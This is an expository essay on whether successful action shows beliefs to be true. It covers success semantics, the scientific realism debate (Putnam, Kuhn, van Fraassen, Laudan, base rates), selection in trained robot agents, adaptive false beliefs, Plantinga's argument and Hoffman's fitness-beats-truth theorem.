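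His own objection is that the comparison never ends. For example, the belief that the water in a pot is boiling can lead someone to cook pasta, which will fail if the pasta is rotten, or to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C, which will fail if the water is too salty. Comparing the two actions removes the rotten pasta and the salt from the belief's truth condition. But very low air pressure would ruin both actions, as would someone knocking over the pot. Each further action removes some obstacles and leaves others. An animal or a small child can do only a few things with a belief, so many obstacles would remain, and the formula would make its beliefs partly about air pressure.

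Dokic and Engel try to save the guarantee by appealing to implicit knowledge. Someone lifting a glass is thereby in a position to know that it isn't glued down, even if the thought never occurs to them, so agents don't need to store endless beliefs about glue and gravity. But, as González de Prado Salas points out, only successful action provides this knowledge. Under Whyte's formula, a false belief must explain the failure when the glass won't move, yet someone who has just failed to lift a glass is in no position to conclude that nothing was holding it.

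Blackburn gives up the guarantee that true beliefs lead to success, so the locked cupboard is no longer a counterexample. He holds instead that when an action succeeds other than by accident, it does so because things are as the agent took them to be. But a bird catches an insect partly because of where the insect is and partly because the air is calm, and the theory has to explain why the bird's inner state is about the insect and not the air. One could count only the factors that belong in a good explanation of the catch. González de Prado Salas doubts that this helps, because what belongs in an explanation depends on who is asking, and someone who studies flight would want the air included.

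Nanay's version covers only the states that directly guide a movement, such as those that represent an apple's position, size and weight to someone reaching for it. He argues that these states aren't beliefs, citing people who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. They miss at first, then learn to hit the basket, and when they take the goggles off they miss again until they relearn. By his account, their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same throughout. A correct guiding state has to raise the chance of success, whatever else the person believes, but doesn't have to guarantee it. So if an apple explodes as someone reaches for it, that is bad luck and doesn't show that the guiding state was incorrect. But the account doesn't obviously stop the state from also representing that the apple isn't about to explode, since that fact raises the chance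 of grasping it too.

None of these repairs succeeds completely, but Nanay's seems the most promising because its claim is the most limited. The state that guides a hand toward an apple is plausibly about the apple's position. But success reveals less about a belief's content the more the belief concerns things the agent can't touch or act on directly.

### The price of defining content by success

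If success semantics is right, saying that an agent's beliefs are true because its actions succeed is close to stating a definition. On Ramsey's account of the chicken, the belief is true by definition if the behaviour is useful, so we can't observe that the behaviour is useful and then discover, as a further fact, that the belief is true.

On Whyte's view, a false belief can sometimes lead to success, as Callum's did on the game show, but it can't lead to success in every action it would cause. So an agent's record of success is still evidence that its beliefs are true, as a sample is evidence about a population. Jack's hundred successful trips are some reason to expect that actions he hasn't yet tried would succeed. But on this view, calling his belief true means only that those actions would succeed too.

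Success semantics weakens the step from true directive beliefs to accuracy about hidden causes. Suppose the two robots, one whose model includes a worn latch and one whose model includes an attendant, can only pull the lever and roll through the door. Their inner states lead to the same actions, which succeed under the same conditions. Success semantics therefore gives both states the same content, something like "this lever usually opens the door", and neither robot is wrong about the cause. If we give each robot an oilcan, the contents differ, because only the robot with the latch in its model has a reason to oil anything. We can't use success semantics to argue that a robot without an oilcan is right about the latch, because the content that makes its model true doesn't include the latch.

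Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 1996 that theories of this kind tie content too closely to success for content to explain success. If having a true belief just means being in a state that leads to success, then explaining Jack's success by his true belief is like explaining why a pill makes people sleep by citing its power to make people sleep. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that we can explain success by citing what an agent's beliefs are about, and that content can explain success only if the theory of content links the two.

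There is a good case for the first half of that reply. We might work out what Jack's belief is about from the many things it would lead him to do, and then say that he put out a particular fire because he believed, correctly, that there was water in the bucket. The definition links his belief to water, but whether the bucket held any that day is a separate fact about the world, and Jack could have been wrong about it.

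But even if the accuracy of a belief would explain success well, success needn't be good evidence that the belief is accurate. To use Jack's record as evidence that he is right about the bucket, and not merely that his trips will keep working, we need a way to tell what his belief is about that doesn't depend on his success. The obvious way is to look at what caused the belief. If Jack formed it by looking into the oak bucket and seeing water, it is a belief about water in that bucket, and the stranger's help cannot make it true. Researchers take a similar approach when they train a probe, a small model that predicts a feature of the world from a network's internal activity. They assign meanings to the activity by what it varies with, not by whether the network succeeds.

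## Kuhn and van Fraassen on success without truth

Physicists can't look at an electron the way Jack can look into his bucket. They believe in electrons largely because theories about them work. So if success is poor evidence for accuracy about hidden causes, much of modern science is open to doubt. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how good success is as evidence.

### The miracle argument

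*Scientific realists* hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, including what they imply about things nobody can observe. Putnam argued that if realism were false, the success of science would be a miracle. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1975) points to theories about electrons, curved space-time and DNA, which correctly predict what people observe. If these things exist and behave roughly as the theories describe, we should expect the predictions to come true. But if there are no electrons, it is hard to see why calculations about electrons give the right answers about lamps and motors.

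Putnam also wants to explain why old theories so often turn out to be approximations of new ones. In Newton's mechanics, a body with mass m and speed v has momentum mv. In Einstein's, its momentum is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the two formulas differ by five parts in a billion. This agreement makes sense if Newton and Einstein described the same things and Einstein described them better.

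The philosopher Richard Boyd, whose work Putnam relies on, argued that this pattern also guides research. Physicists look for new theories in which the old laws come out approximately true. If they believed only that the old theory's predictions were right, they would have no reason to restrict themselves this way, since there are many other, often easier, ways to get the same predictions. The strategy has led to discoveries such as Neptune and the positron. Boyd's explanation is that the old laws are approximately true.

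Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, sets out the argument as follows.

1. It is reasonable to believe that the best available explanation of any fact is true.
2. All of a certain theory's predictions about observable things are true.
3. The truth of the theory explains this fact, and no available rival explains it as well.
4. So it is reasonable to believe that the theory is true.

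This conclusion goes well beyond Putnam's argument about directive beliefs, which shows only that a successful agent is mostly right about what its actions bring about. Still, Musgrave grants that the best available explanation may turn out to be false, in which case people were wrong to believe it but not unreasonable. The main dispute is over the third step, because Thomas Kuhn and Bas van Fraassen both explain success without appealing to truth about hidden things.

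### Kuhn on progress without a destination

Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that theories could keep getting better without getting closer to the truth. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he measures scientific achievement by the number of problems solved. Scientists in a field usually share a *paradigm*, a body of theory, methods and model solutions that they apply to detailed puzzles. They give it up only when they repeatedly fail to solve some puzzles and a rival appears. The rival has to solve a well-known problem that nothing else can solve and seem likely to keep most of the existing solutions. A community that chooses its theories this way will almost inevitably solve more problems, and more precisely, though it may abandon a few old ones.

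Kuhn compares this process to evolution. He thinks the idea that evolution has no goal was what most disturbed Darwin's contemporaries. Eyes and hands developed step by step from what was there before, without any plan. Kuhn suggests that we can likewise explain the success of science by how scientists improve on what they have, without supposing that they are approaching "a permanent fixed scientific truth".

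When critics called this relativism, Kuhn replied in a 1969 postscript that scientific progress is real, because an outsider could reliably tell later theories from earlier ones by their more accurate predictions and the number of problems they solve. But he saw no consistent direction in successive theories' accounts of what the world contains. He thought Einstein's general relativity was closer in some important respects to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. For example, Newton's successors came to accept gravitational attraction without further explanation. Einstein explained it, and Kuhn (1962) observes that this brought back standards more like those of Newton's predecessors.

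Putnam and Kuhn look at different features of the same history. The formulas for momentum agree more closely as speeds get lower, while the accounts of what gravity is did not keep developing in one direction. Putnam has a good reply in the case of particles. Nothing exactly fits the physicist Niels Bohr's early description of the electron, but there are particles with the charge and mass he described, and their flow is the electric current in a wire. We can reasonably say that Bohr was talking about these particles and was wrong about some of their properties. This reply doesn't help much with gravity, because the disagreement there is about what kind of thing gravity is.

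Kuhn explains why scientists choose theories that solve more puzzles, but not why there are such theories to find, which the realist tries to explain. Kuhn admits that the question "What must the world be like in order that man may know it?" is as old as science and remains unanswered.

Kuhn's account of progress fits *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are tools for making predictions and not descriptions of hidden things, since he compares theories as instruments for solving puzzles. But he also holds that scientists learn from a theory which entities nature contains and how they behave, which doesn't fit that view. An instrumentalist also usually needs a stock of plain observations for theories to predict, and Kuhn doubts that there is one. He writes that where a layman looking into a cloud chamber sees droplets, a trained physicist literally sees the tracks of electrons. He rejects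 comparing a theory's whole list of entities with what is "really there", because he thinks nobody can say what is really there without using some theory.

### Van Fraassen on being right about everything observable

Van Fraassen is much less radical about what theories mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a constructive empiricist can take theories literally, so "there are electrons" is true or false. But he thinks scientists can accept and use a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist.

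Van Fraassen's view, *constructive empiricism*, relies on the idea of *empirical adequacy*. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, whether or not it is right about the rest. Park (2020), in *Formulational vs. Epistemological Debates Concerning Scientific Realism*, quotes van Fraassen's contrast between this view and realism. Realists hold that science aims at a literally true story of the world, and that accepting a theory involves believing it. Constructive empiricists hold that science aims at empirical adequacy, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, along with a commitment to use it to explain and predict things.

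The belief that a theory is empirically adequate is still a strong one, because it covers observations that nobody has made. Musgrave points out that it involves two leaps, one from the tested cases of a regularity to all its cases, and another from the tested regularities to all those the theory implies. So van Fraassen takes a risk in holding this belief, though a smaller one than the realist takes.

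Van Fraassen is willing to infer unseen causes when they are observable. If he hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese keeps disappearing, he concludes that a mouse has moved in. People can see mice, so anyone who believes that all observable things are as if there is a mouse thereby believes there is a mouse. But someone can believe that all observable things are as if there are electrons without believing that electrons exist, because electrons are unobservable.

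The worn latch in the corridor is like the mouse. The robots can't sense it, but a person could open the wall and look. A cause can therefore be hidden from a particular agent without being unobservable in van Fraassen's sense. Because the latch is observable, the model with an attendant behind the door is not empirically adequate, even though it correctly predicts every pull of the lever. A molecule of vitamin C is more like an electron, which van Fraassen counts as unobservable.

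In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen answers the miracle argument with the example of a mouse that runs away from a cat. St Augustine explained this behaviour by supposing that the mouse perceives the cat as its enemy, so that its thought matches the way things are. Van Fraassen replies that a Darwinian doesn't need this match to explain the behaviour, because species that couldn't cope with their enemies no longer exist. He finds the success of current theories unsurprising for a similar reason. Theories also face fierce competition, in which scientists discarded the ones that failed and kept those that "latched on to actual regularities in nature".

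This is a *selection explanation*, on which the survivors succeed because someone or something discarded whatever failed. Park thinks this explanation fits badly with van Fraassen's talk of the aims of science, since Darwinian selection has no aim. But this doesn't seem a serious problem, because a selection explanation also works for domestic pigeons, even though their breeders have aims.

### Successful theories that were false

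Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argues that the history of science contains many successful theories that turned out to be false. We would expect few if only true theories could succeed. Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has worked well in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and covered a broad range of facts. His list of such theories, much of which Psillos reproduces, includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, the caloric theory of heat, the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the theory of the optical ether.

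Eighteenth-century chemists thought that things gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned. They believed that a metal heated in air lost phlogiston and turned into a powder, which they called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal turned it back into metal. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so they thought it was rich in phlogiston and passed some to the calx. The theory connected burning, rusting and smelting, and a smelter who acted on it got his metal. But phlogiston doesn't exist. Burning combines a substance with oxygen, and charcoal turns the calx back into metal by removing oxygen from it.

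The optical ether, which physicists have since dropped, is a harder case for the realist because it belonged to a theory that correctly predicted something nobody expected. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a theory of light as waves in an ether, a medium thought to fill space. Siméon Denis Poisson calculated that, if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

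Such cases suggest an argument that Putnam himself took seriously. If the theoretical terms of past science keep turning out to refer to nothing, then those of present science probably refer to nothing either. Laudan adds that being right about what exists doesn't guarantee success. The theory that continents move was strikingly unsuccessful for about thirty years, and eighteenth-century theories of chemical atoms did so badly that most chemists gave them up.

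Musgrave replies that most of Laudan's examples were only partly successful, since they made false predictions as well as true ones. No sensible realist explains the partial success of a refuted theory by saying that the whole theory is true, but part of it may be. "All swans are white" is false because Australia has black swans, but it served European birdwatchers well because all European swans are white. Similarly, Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at rest but correctly predicted when the outer planets would seem to move backwards. In his model, each of these planets moved around a small circle once a year. They actually seem to move backwards because the Earth overtakes them as it makes its yearly orbit of the Sun, so Ptolemy had the period right but attributed the Earth's motion to the planets.

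One can treat Laudan's cases the same way. The phlogiston chemists were right that smelting reverses what happens when a metal burns, and Fresnel was right that light can add up and cancel out as waves do. This seems a good answer to the charge that success has nothing to do with truth. But success can show that a model gets something right without showing which part is right. Musgrave grants that typically a later theory shows where the earlier one holds true. A physicist who saw Arago's bright spot had good reason to think that something in Fresnel's theory was right, but much less reason to think that the ether was the part to give up.

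### What selection explains and what it leaves out

The philosopher Peter Lipton compared van Fraassen's explanation to a club that admits only redheads. The admission rule explains why everyone in the club has red hair, but not why a particular member, say Tom, does, since he would have had it even if he had never applied. Similarly, selection explains why textbooks are full of successful theories, but not why quantum mechanics predicts so well. Kukla (1996), in *Antirealist Explanations of the Success of Science*, is sympathetic to antirealism but agrees with the realist Jarrett Leplin that the Darwinian explanation isn't the kind of alternative the debate requires.

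The two explanations are therefore compatible. Scientists may have kept quantum mechanics because it predicted well, and it may have predicted well because it is roughly true. Still, van Fraassen's point somewhat weakens the miracle argument, because the success of nearly all the theories scientists now use is less surprising once we know how many they threw away.

Selection explains least well the successful prediction of facts that were not used to construct the theory. Musgrave illustrates this with a scientist who suspects that a quantity P depends linearly on a quantity Q. She measures P as 3 when Q is 0 and as 10 when Q is 1, so she concludes that P = 7Q + 3. Her formula unsurprisingly fits both measurements, since she used them to construct it.

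Many other formulas fit them too. For any number k,

P = 7Q + 3 + kQ(Q − 1)

also gives 3 when Q is 0 and 10 when Q is 1, because the last term is then zero. When Q is 5, the straight line gives 38 and the other formulas give 38 + 20k. If the scientist now measures P at 5 and gets 38, this is a *novel* success, and it rules out every formula in the family except hers. The earlier selection can't explain it, because all the formulas had passed the earlier tests equally well. Musgrave thinks that only novel success needs explaining by truth or partial truth, and he allows that even some novel successes are lucky accidents.

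Selection could also explain this success in one case. Suppose a thousand scientists had each picked a different value of k, and people remembered only the one who correctly predicted 38. Her success at Q = 5 would then be no more remarkable than a lottery winner's. But if she went on to get P right at Q = 9, selection wouldn't explain that later success.

### How antirealists explain success on new tests

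Some defenders of van Fraassen reply that continued success needs no special explanation. K. Brad Wray argues that we should expect theories with a good record to keep doing well, just as we expect a species that has survived until now to go on surviving unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive. This expectation seems reasonable, but the argument doesn't explain why it comes true. And a novel prediction is a case where the environment has changed, since scientists are applying the theory to something they weren't considering when they chose it.

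Kukla finds more promise in Arthur Fine's suggestion that the empirical adequacy of theories already explains their success. On this view, Fresnel's theory correctly predicted the bright spot because it is right about observable things of that kind, and the explanation doesn't need to mention the ether. Musgrave objects that this is circular. A theory is empirically adequate if all its observable predictions are true, so its adequacy can't explain why they are all true. The explanation isn't circular if we ask only why the predictions that people have checked are true, since empirical adequacy covers many more. But it explains little, a bit like saying that one raven is black because all ravens are.

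Kyle Stanford offers another antirealist explanation. He suggests that a false theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory, whatever that may be. Musgrave thinks this adds little to the claim that things look as if the false theory were true. To explain why Ptolemy could predict the backward motion of the planets, we have to mention that the Earth goes around the Sun once a year, not just that some true theory makes the same predictions.

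Musgrave's criticisms show that truth would be a better explanation than these rivals, but that may not make it more likely to be correct. He concedes that no evidence could favour a theory over the claim that everything observable is as if the theory were true, because both imply the same observations. He prefers the theory because it explains more. One of his own examples suggests caution, because the belief that explained more was false. Ancient astronomers explained the motion of the stars by supposing that they were fixed to an invisible sphere that turns once a day. The sphere doesn't exist, yet the claim that the stars move as if they were fixed to one, which explains much less, is accurate enough for navigators to use.

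Another objection is that realism explains very little. Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, argues that scientists usually reject explanations that neither make new predictions nor connect apparently separate facts. For example, the biologist Hans Driesch found that sea urchin embryos cut in half at an early stage could still grow into complete urchins. He attributed this to an "entelechy", a non-physical factor that directs development. Nothing new followed from this explanation, and most of his contemporaries rejected it. Frost-Arnold thinks the claim that mature scientific theories are typically approximately true also fails to make new predictions or connect separate facts. So philosophers who want to use only the methods of science shouldn't accept realism because of the miracle argument.

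This is a strong objection to realism as a sweeping claim about science, but a much weaker objection to belief in particular things, such as electrons. The hypothesis that electrons exist has led to many new predictions and connects facts about chemistry, electricity and light. Realists would probably do better to argue for each theory separately, from its own novel successes.

### How many successful theories are false?

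The miracle argument has a further problem, which remains even if false theories rarely succeed. Suppose 1% of candidate theories are true, and that true theories succeed 95% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, we would expect 95 true theories and 495 false ones to succeed, so most successful theories would be false.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
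| Successful | 95 | 495 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 successful theories are true, or about 16%. Success has made each of them sixteen times more likely to be true than it was at the start, but a successful theory is still probably false. In symbols, with T for "the theory is true" and S for "it succeeds",

P(T | S) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

The 1% is the *base rate*, the share of true theories among all the candidates. "It would be a miracle if a false theory succeeded" means that P(S | not T) is small. Inferring from this that P(not T | S) is also small ignores the base rate. Leader (2013) concludes in *The No Miracles Argument* that the probabilistic version of the miracle argument is open to a fallacy.

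The figures are only illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with the base rate. If 10% of candidates are true, a successful theory has a 68% chance of being true, and if half are, the chance is 95%. But nobody has a list of all candidate theories, let alone a count of the true ones. Realists could appeal to Boyd's point that physicists consider only theories that preserve the old laws as approximations. That would raise the base rate if the old laws are approximately true, but this is what the realist was trying to establish. Leader proposes instead that scientists end up with many more true theories than false ones because of the way they test hypotheses statistically. But with the pass rates above, true theories would outnumber false ones among the successes only if more than 5% of the candidates were true.

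Further tests can overcome a low base rate, but they have to differ in ways that would catch different errors. If the 590 successful theories face a second test with the same pass rates, about 90 true ones and 25 false ones will pass, so a theory that passes both has a 78% chance of being true. After a third such test the chance is about 99%. These figures hold only if a false theory that has passed one test is no more likely than other false theories to pass the next, which is often not the case. A chemist who had smelted copper with the help of the phlogiston theory could go on to smelt tin and lead, and the theory would succeed each time for the same reason. If every false theory that passed the first test also passes the second, the second test leaves the chance of truth at 16% or slightly lower.

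### Selection in learned agents

Training a neural network to act is also a kind of selection. Training adjusts the network's many numbers step by step, favouring settings that score well on the training tasks. A trained agent's success on those tasks is therefore no more of a miracle than a line fitting the points used to draw it. This explanation applies equally whether the agent has an accurate model, a memorised table of responses or a set of rules like those of the robot Herbert.

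Success on new tasks is different. Suppose the robot that has one attempt to leave the corridor, either by the lever, which has a 70% chance of working, or by the side passage, now has a display showing the chance that the passage is clear. Engineers train it with the display at 60%, where it should pull the lever, and at 80%, where it should take the passage. If the robot takes the passage whenever the display is above some switching point, any switching point between 60% and 80% gets a perfect training score.

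Now the engineers test the robot with the display at 65%. If training was equally likely to leave the switching point anywhere between 60% and 80%, the robot has a 75% chance of choosing correctly, so they learn little from a correct choice. They learn more by testing it at both 69% and 71%. The robot gets both right only if its switching point is between those figures, which has a 10% chance. If it succeeds, selection on the training tasks explains why its switching point is somewhere between 60% and 80%, but not why it is so close to the lever's true rate. The robot may have been lucky, or it may have learned the rate from its many pulls of the lever during training.

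The engineers have to be sure that the tests were new to the selection process. If they train 1,000 such robots, about 100 will pass at both 69% and 71% by chance. If they keep one of those and discard the others, selection explains its success on these tests, just as it explains its success in training. They would need new tests to learn anything more about it.

An agent can succeed even on new tasks without a true account of what lies behind them. A mouse that runs from anything large and fast will escape from a fox as well as from a cat, though it has never met a fox and may have no idea of an enemy. Its rule works because cats and foxes share something that matters for survival. Similarly, a robot that does well at 69% and 71% has learned to track the lever's rate of success, but it would make the same choices whether its model contained a latch or an attendant. We can infer that the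 robot is right about outcomes over a wider range than its training covered. Van Fraassen would infer no more than this, and these tests give us no reason to do so.

Engineers can train the same kind of agent a thousand times from different starting points, whereas philosophers of science can't rerun the history of physics to see how often false theories succeed. In a simulated world, engineers also know the true transition function. If the agents have explicit models, engineers can check each model's predictions against that function and count how many of the agents that succeed on new tasks have inaccurate models. They would have to check the predictions directly, because a model trained only to predict the value of an agent's options can help the agent succeed while being inaccurate about much else.

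## When inaccurate beliefs serve an agent as well or better

Since natural selection acts only on results, a false belief that leads to the right action is as good as a true one. How false the belief can be depends on what other decisions the agent has to make.

### A rustle in the grass

Suppose an animal on open ground hears a rustle that has a 10% chance of coming from a predator. Being caught would reduce the animal's fitness (its prospects of surviving and reproducing) by 100 units, and running for cover would reduce it by 5. Staying has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, so the animal should run. If it believes that the chance of a predator is p, and weighs the losses correctly, it will run whenever 100p is greater than 5, which means whenever p is above 5%. An animal that puts the chance at 60% is badly wrong, but it runs whenever it hears this rustle, just as an accurate animal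 would.

Now suppose the animal hears the same kind of rustle in two other places. It loses 12 by leaving a rich feeding patch and 30 by moving its young from the nest. In each place, the precaution saves the same 100 if there is a predator.

| Precaution | Cost | Worth taking if the chance is above | Right choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run for cover | 5 | 5% | take it |
| Leave the feeding patch | 12 | 12% | stay |
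| Move the young | 30 | 30% | stay |

The animal that puts the probability at 60% takes all three precautions. It loses 2 units on average each time it leaves the patch and 20 each time it moves its young. It would have to put the probability between 5% and 12% to choose correctly in all three places.

The decision at the nest adds nothing to this result, because any belief low enough to keep the animal at the patch also keeps it at the nest. A new decision narrows the range only if its break-even point falls inside the range the other decisions leave open. For example, a precaution with a break-even point of 9% would narrow it to between 9% and 12%. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with many goals rests on a formal version of this idea.

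### Better safe than sorry

In the first decision, the exaggerated belief neither helped nor harmed the agent. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1990 that false beliefs can be an advantage. A creature that assumes danger on very slight evidence will be wrong more often than one that waits for more, but for reproduction, Stich wrote, "it is often better to be safe (and wrong) than sorry". *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay 2023) illustrates the argument with two mice. Mouse A takes anything that approaches for a cat, even the shadow of a plane, and runs. Mouse B runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. Mouse B is right more often, but it would not run from a cat without whiskers, which could kill it.

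Suppose each mouse hears 100 rustles, ten of them made by cats, and loses 5 points each time it runs and 100 each time it is caught. Mouse A runs every time and loses 500. If mouse B never runs from a harmless noise but fails to notice half the cats, it loses 5 × 5 + 5 × 100 = 525, so mouse A does slightly better despite 90 false alarms. If mouse B misses only one cat in ten, it loses 145 and does much better. But if a mouse loses 1,000 points when caught, mouse A does better even when mouse B misses only one cat in 20. Dennett replied to Stich that circumstances which reward false beliefs are rare. Nanay doubts this, and judging by these figures, such circumstances needn't be rare when a single mistake is fatal.

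Mouse A is not clearly less accurate than mouse B, though. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of reliability. The first is the probability that there is a cat when the mouse believes there is one, which is 10% for mouse A and 100% for mouse B. The second is the probability that the mouse believes there is a cat when there is one, which is 100% for mouse A and 50% for the less alert version of mouse B. Nanay argues that an animal with limited resources has to trade one kind against the other, and that the best balance depends on its surroundings. An animal should miss nothing edible where food is scarce and safe, but avoiding false positives matters more where much of what looks like food is poisonous.

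Stich's argument also depends on beliefs being all or nothing. A third mouse could believe that there is a 10% chance of a cat, and run. It would do as well as mouse A without holding any false belief, and it would also know to stay with its young, whereas mouse A would move them at every rustle. A commenter at Leiter Reports (2019) recounts an example of Christopher Peacocke's, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and survives because it runs sooner. The same reply applies, since an animal that saw the distance correctly could start running at 30 feet.

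Some errors are harder to replace with caution. If an animal underrates the harm of capture, treating it as 10 instead of 100, it will run only if it thinks a predator is more likely than not to be there. Such an animal is better off believing the chance is 60% than correctly believing it is 10%, because its two errors cancel out. The commenter at Leiter Reports also mentions work by Adrienne Prettyman on systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart.

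An error can also benefit an agent because of how others respond to it. Suppose two equally strong animals meet over food worth 10, and a fight would do each of them harm worth 8. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 5 − 8 = −3 on average, and an animal that knows this will leave if it expects the other to fight. An animal that is sure it will win expects 10 − 8 = 2, so it always fights. Accurate rivals that recognise this leave, and it gets the food. When two such animals meet, they lose 3 each on average, so the false belief helps only while it is rare. He and Libgober (2020, revised 2025) study more generally how selection acts on accurate and inaccurate models. Their agents start from different models of a game, some wrong, and each adopts the belief that best fits its own data among those its model allows. Whether a model persists depends on how well the agents that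 hold it do. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, argue that one type of false belief, the positive illusion, is adaptive in itself. Overconfidence in one's own strength would be an example.

Nanay makes an exception for the states that directly guide movement, the same states his version of success semantics covers. Even mouse A has to be right about where its hole is. Someone who catches a hand grenade dies because they judged its position and size correctly, but the same ability would have let them duck. Nanay argues that for these states there is no trade-off between the two kinds of reliability. The hole is in exactly one place, so a mouse that wrongly takes it to be on the left has also missed that it is on the right. This seems correct, and it means even an agent with many useful false beliefs must be right about some of what is around it.

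### Stich on truth and its rivals

Stich (1991), a summary of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, gives a second argument, which doesn't depend on cautious animals. Stich imagines a genie who offers to change how our minds work so that we have more true beliefs, and thinks we have no special reason to accept. A belief is a brain state, and it is true or false only under some way of matching brain states to facts. We match "Thales drank water" to the fact that a certain ancient sage drank H₂O. We could instead match it to the fact that he drank either H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary substance. The belief would then have a different property, which Stich calls TRUTH\*. There are countless properties of this kind, and Stich thinks it would be surprising if truth, the one we inherited, were the most useful for our beliefs to have.

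We can construct a more useful one for the mice. Let "there is a cat" be TRUE\* whenever the chance of a cat is high enough to make running worthwhile. All of mouse A's beliefs are then TRUE\*, and when each run takes 5 units, mouse A does better with them than mouse B does with true beliefs.

This shows less than it seems to, because even under the new matching, mouse A is right that the risk is above 5%, which is a fact about the world. TRUTH\* is also useful for only one decision. At the nest the threshold is 30%, so the mouse would need another version of TRUTH\* there, and another if it stood to lose more or less by running. An accurate belief that the risk is 10% works for all of these decisions.

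### Plantinga's evolutionary argument

Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, uses the gap between useful and true beliefs against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he argues that people who accept both naturalism and evolution have a reason to distrust their own minds, and therefore those two beliefs. The relevant premise is that P(R | N&E) is low, where R is the claim that a creature's ways of forming beliefs mostly produce true ones, N is naturalism and E is evolution.

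To avoid bias in our own favour, Plantinga asks about creatures like us on another planet. He considers four ways their beliefs might relate to their behaviour.

1. Their beliefs don't cause their behaviour at all.
2. Their beliefs cause behaviour through their physical properties as brain states, but what the beliefs are about makes no difference.
3. What they believe affects what they do, but makes them less fit.
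4. What they believe affects what they do and makes them fitter.

If C₁ to C₄ stand for these possibilities, then

P(R | N&E) = Σ P(Cᵢ | N&E) × P(R | N&E & Cᵢ).

Plantinga thinks R is improbable on the first three. On the first two, selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones, because a belief's truth makes no difference to behaviour. Even on the fourth, the common-sense view, he thinks R is less probable than most people assume, because actions result from beliefs and desires together. His example is Paul, a prehistoric man who sees a tiger and runs. Perhaps Paul wants to be eaten by a tiger but thinks this one is unlikely to eat him, so he runs off to look for one that is more likely to. Perhaps he thinks the tiger is a cuddly cat and that the way to pet it is to run away. Or perhaps he thinks it is an illusion and has resolved to run a mile at top speed whenever he sees it, to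 keep his weight down.

Each of these stories explains how Paul escapes one tiger, but poorly explains how he would survive in other situations. If he wants a tiger to eat him, he will walk up to a sleeping one that looks hungry enough. If he thinks that running away is how to pet an animal, he will also run from a puppy he wants to pet. And if he has only resolved to run a mile, he has no reason to run away from the tiger rather than toward it. One could repair each story by adding odd beliefs and desires, but natural selection works on habits of forming beliefs, and it is hard to think of a habit that would produce all the right repairs.

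One kind of false belief survives this objection. Suppose Paul thinks tigers are vengeful spirits that eat people, hunt at night and fear fire. He is wrong about what tigers are but right about everything he needs to act on, so escaping from them will not correct his mistake. Plantinga's premise therefore seems too pessimistic about beliefs that guide action, but quite reasonable about beliefs concerning hidden causes. Plantinga himself allows that even if selection for good behaviour made everyday beliefs reliable, it would not show whether our beliefs about philosophy or highly abstract science are reliable.

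Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, attacks the second possibility, which Plantinga considers very probable if naturalism is true. Law replies that Plantinga must assume there is no conceptual link between what a belief is about and what it leads a creature to do, and that such links very plausibly exist. If success semantics is even partly right, for example, a state that makes Paul run from tigers, warn his children about them and build fires at night can't be the belief that tigers are cuddly. Fitelson and Sober, in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, find serious errors in Plantinga's argument and in another he gives, which aims to show that evolution and naturalism are probably false given that our minds are reliable.

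### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman raises a similar doubt about perception, comparing what we see to the icons on a computer desktop. Two files can sit in the same folder on the screen but be stored far apart on the disk, and the desktop is useful because it hides this. According to Mark and colleagues (2010), such an interface also saves an organism time and energy. Hoffman concludes that even space and time may be features of our interface and not of the world.

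Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues support this view with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. The world can be in various states w, each with a prior probability and a fitness payoff f(w). An organism observes the state only through a perception x, which several states can produce. When it chooses between options that produce different perceptions, it can follow either of two strategies.

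- *Truth* works out the most probable state behind each perception and picks the option whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
- *Fitness-only* works out the expected payoff of each perception, F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x), and picks the highest.

Both strategies use the same knowledge of the prior probabilities, the chance that each state produces each perception, and the payoffs. In the paper's example, an organism chooses between two foods based on the signals they give off.

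| Food | Prior probability | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, signal 1 most probably comes from food B (9/13) and signal 2 from food C (3/5). Since B is worth more than C, Truth picks signal 1. But the expected payoffs are

F(signal 1) = (1/13) × 20 + (9/13) × 4 + (3/13) × 3 = 5

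F(signal 2) = (1/5) × 20 + (1/5) × 4 + (3/5) × 3 = 6.6

so Fitness-only picks signal 2 and does better. Truth has ignored a one-in-five chance of the best food.

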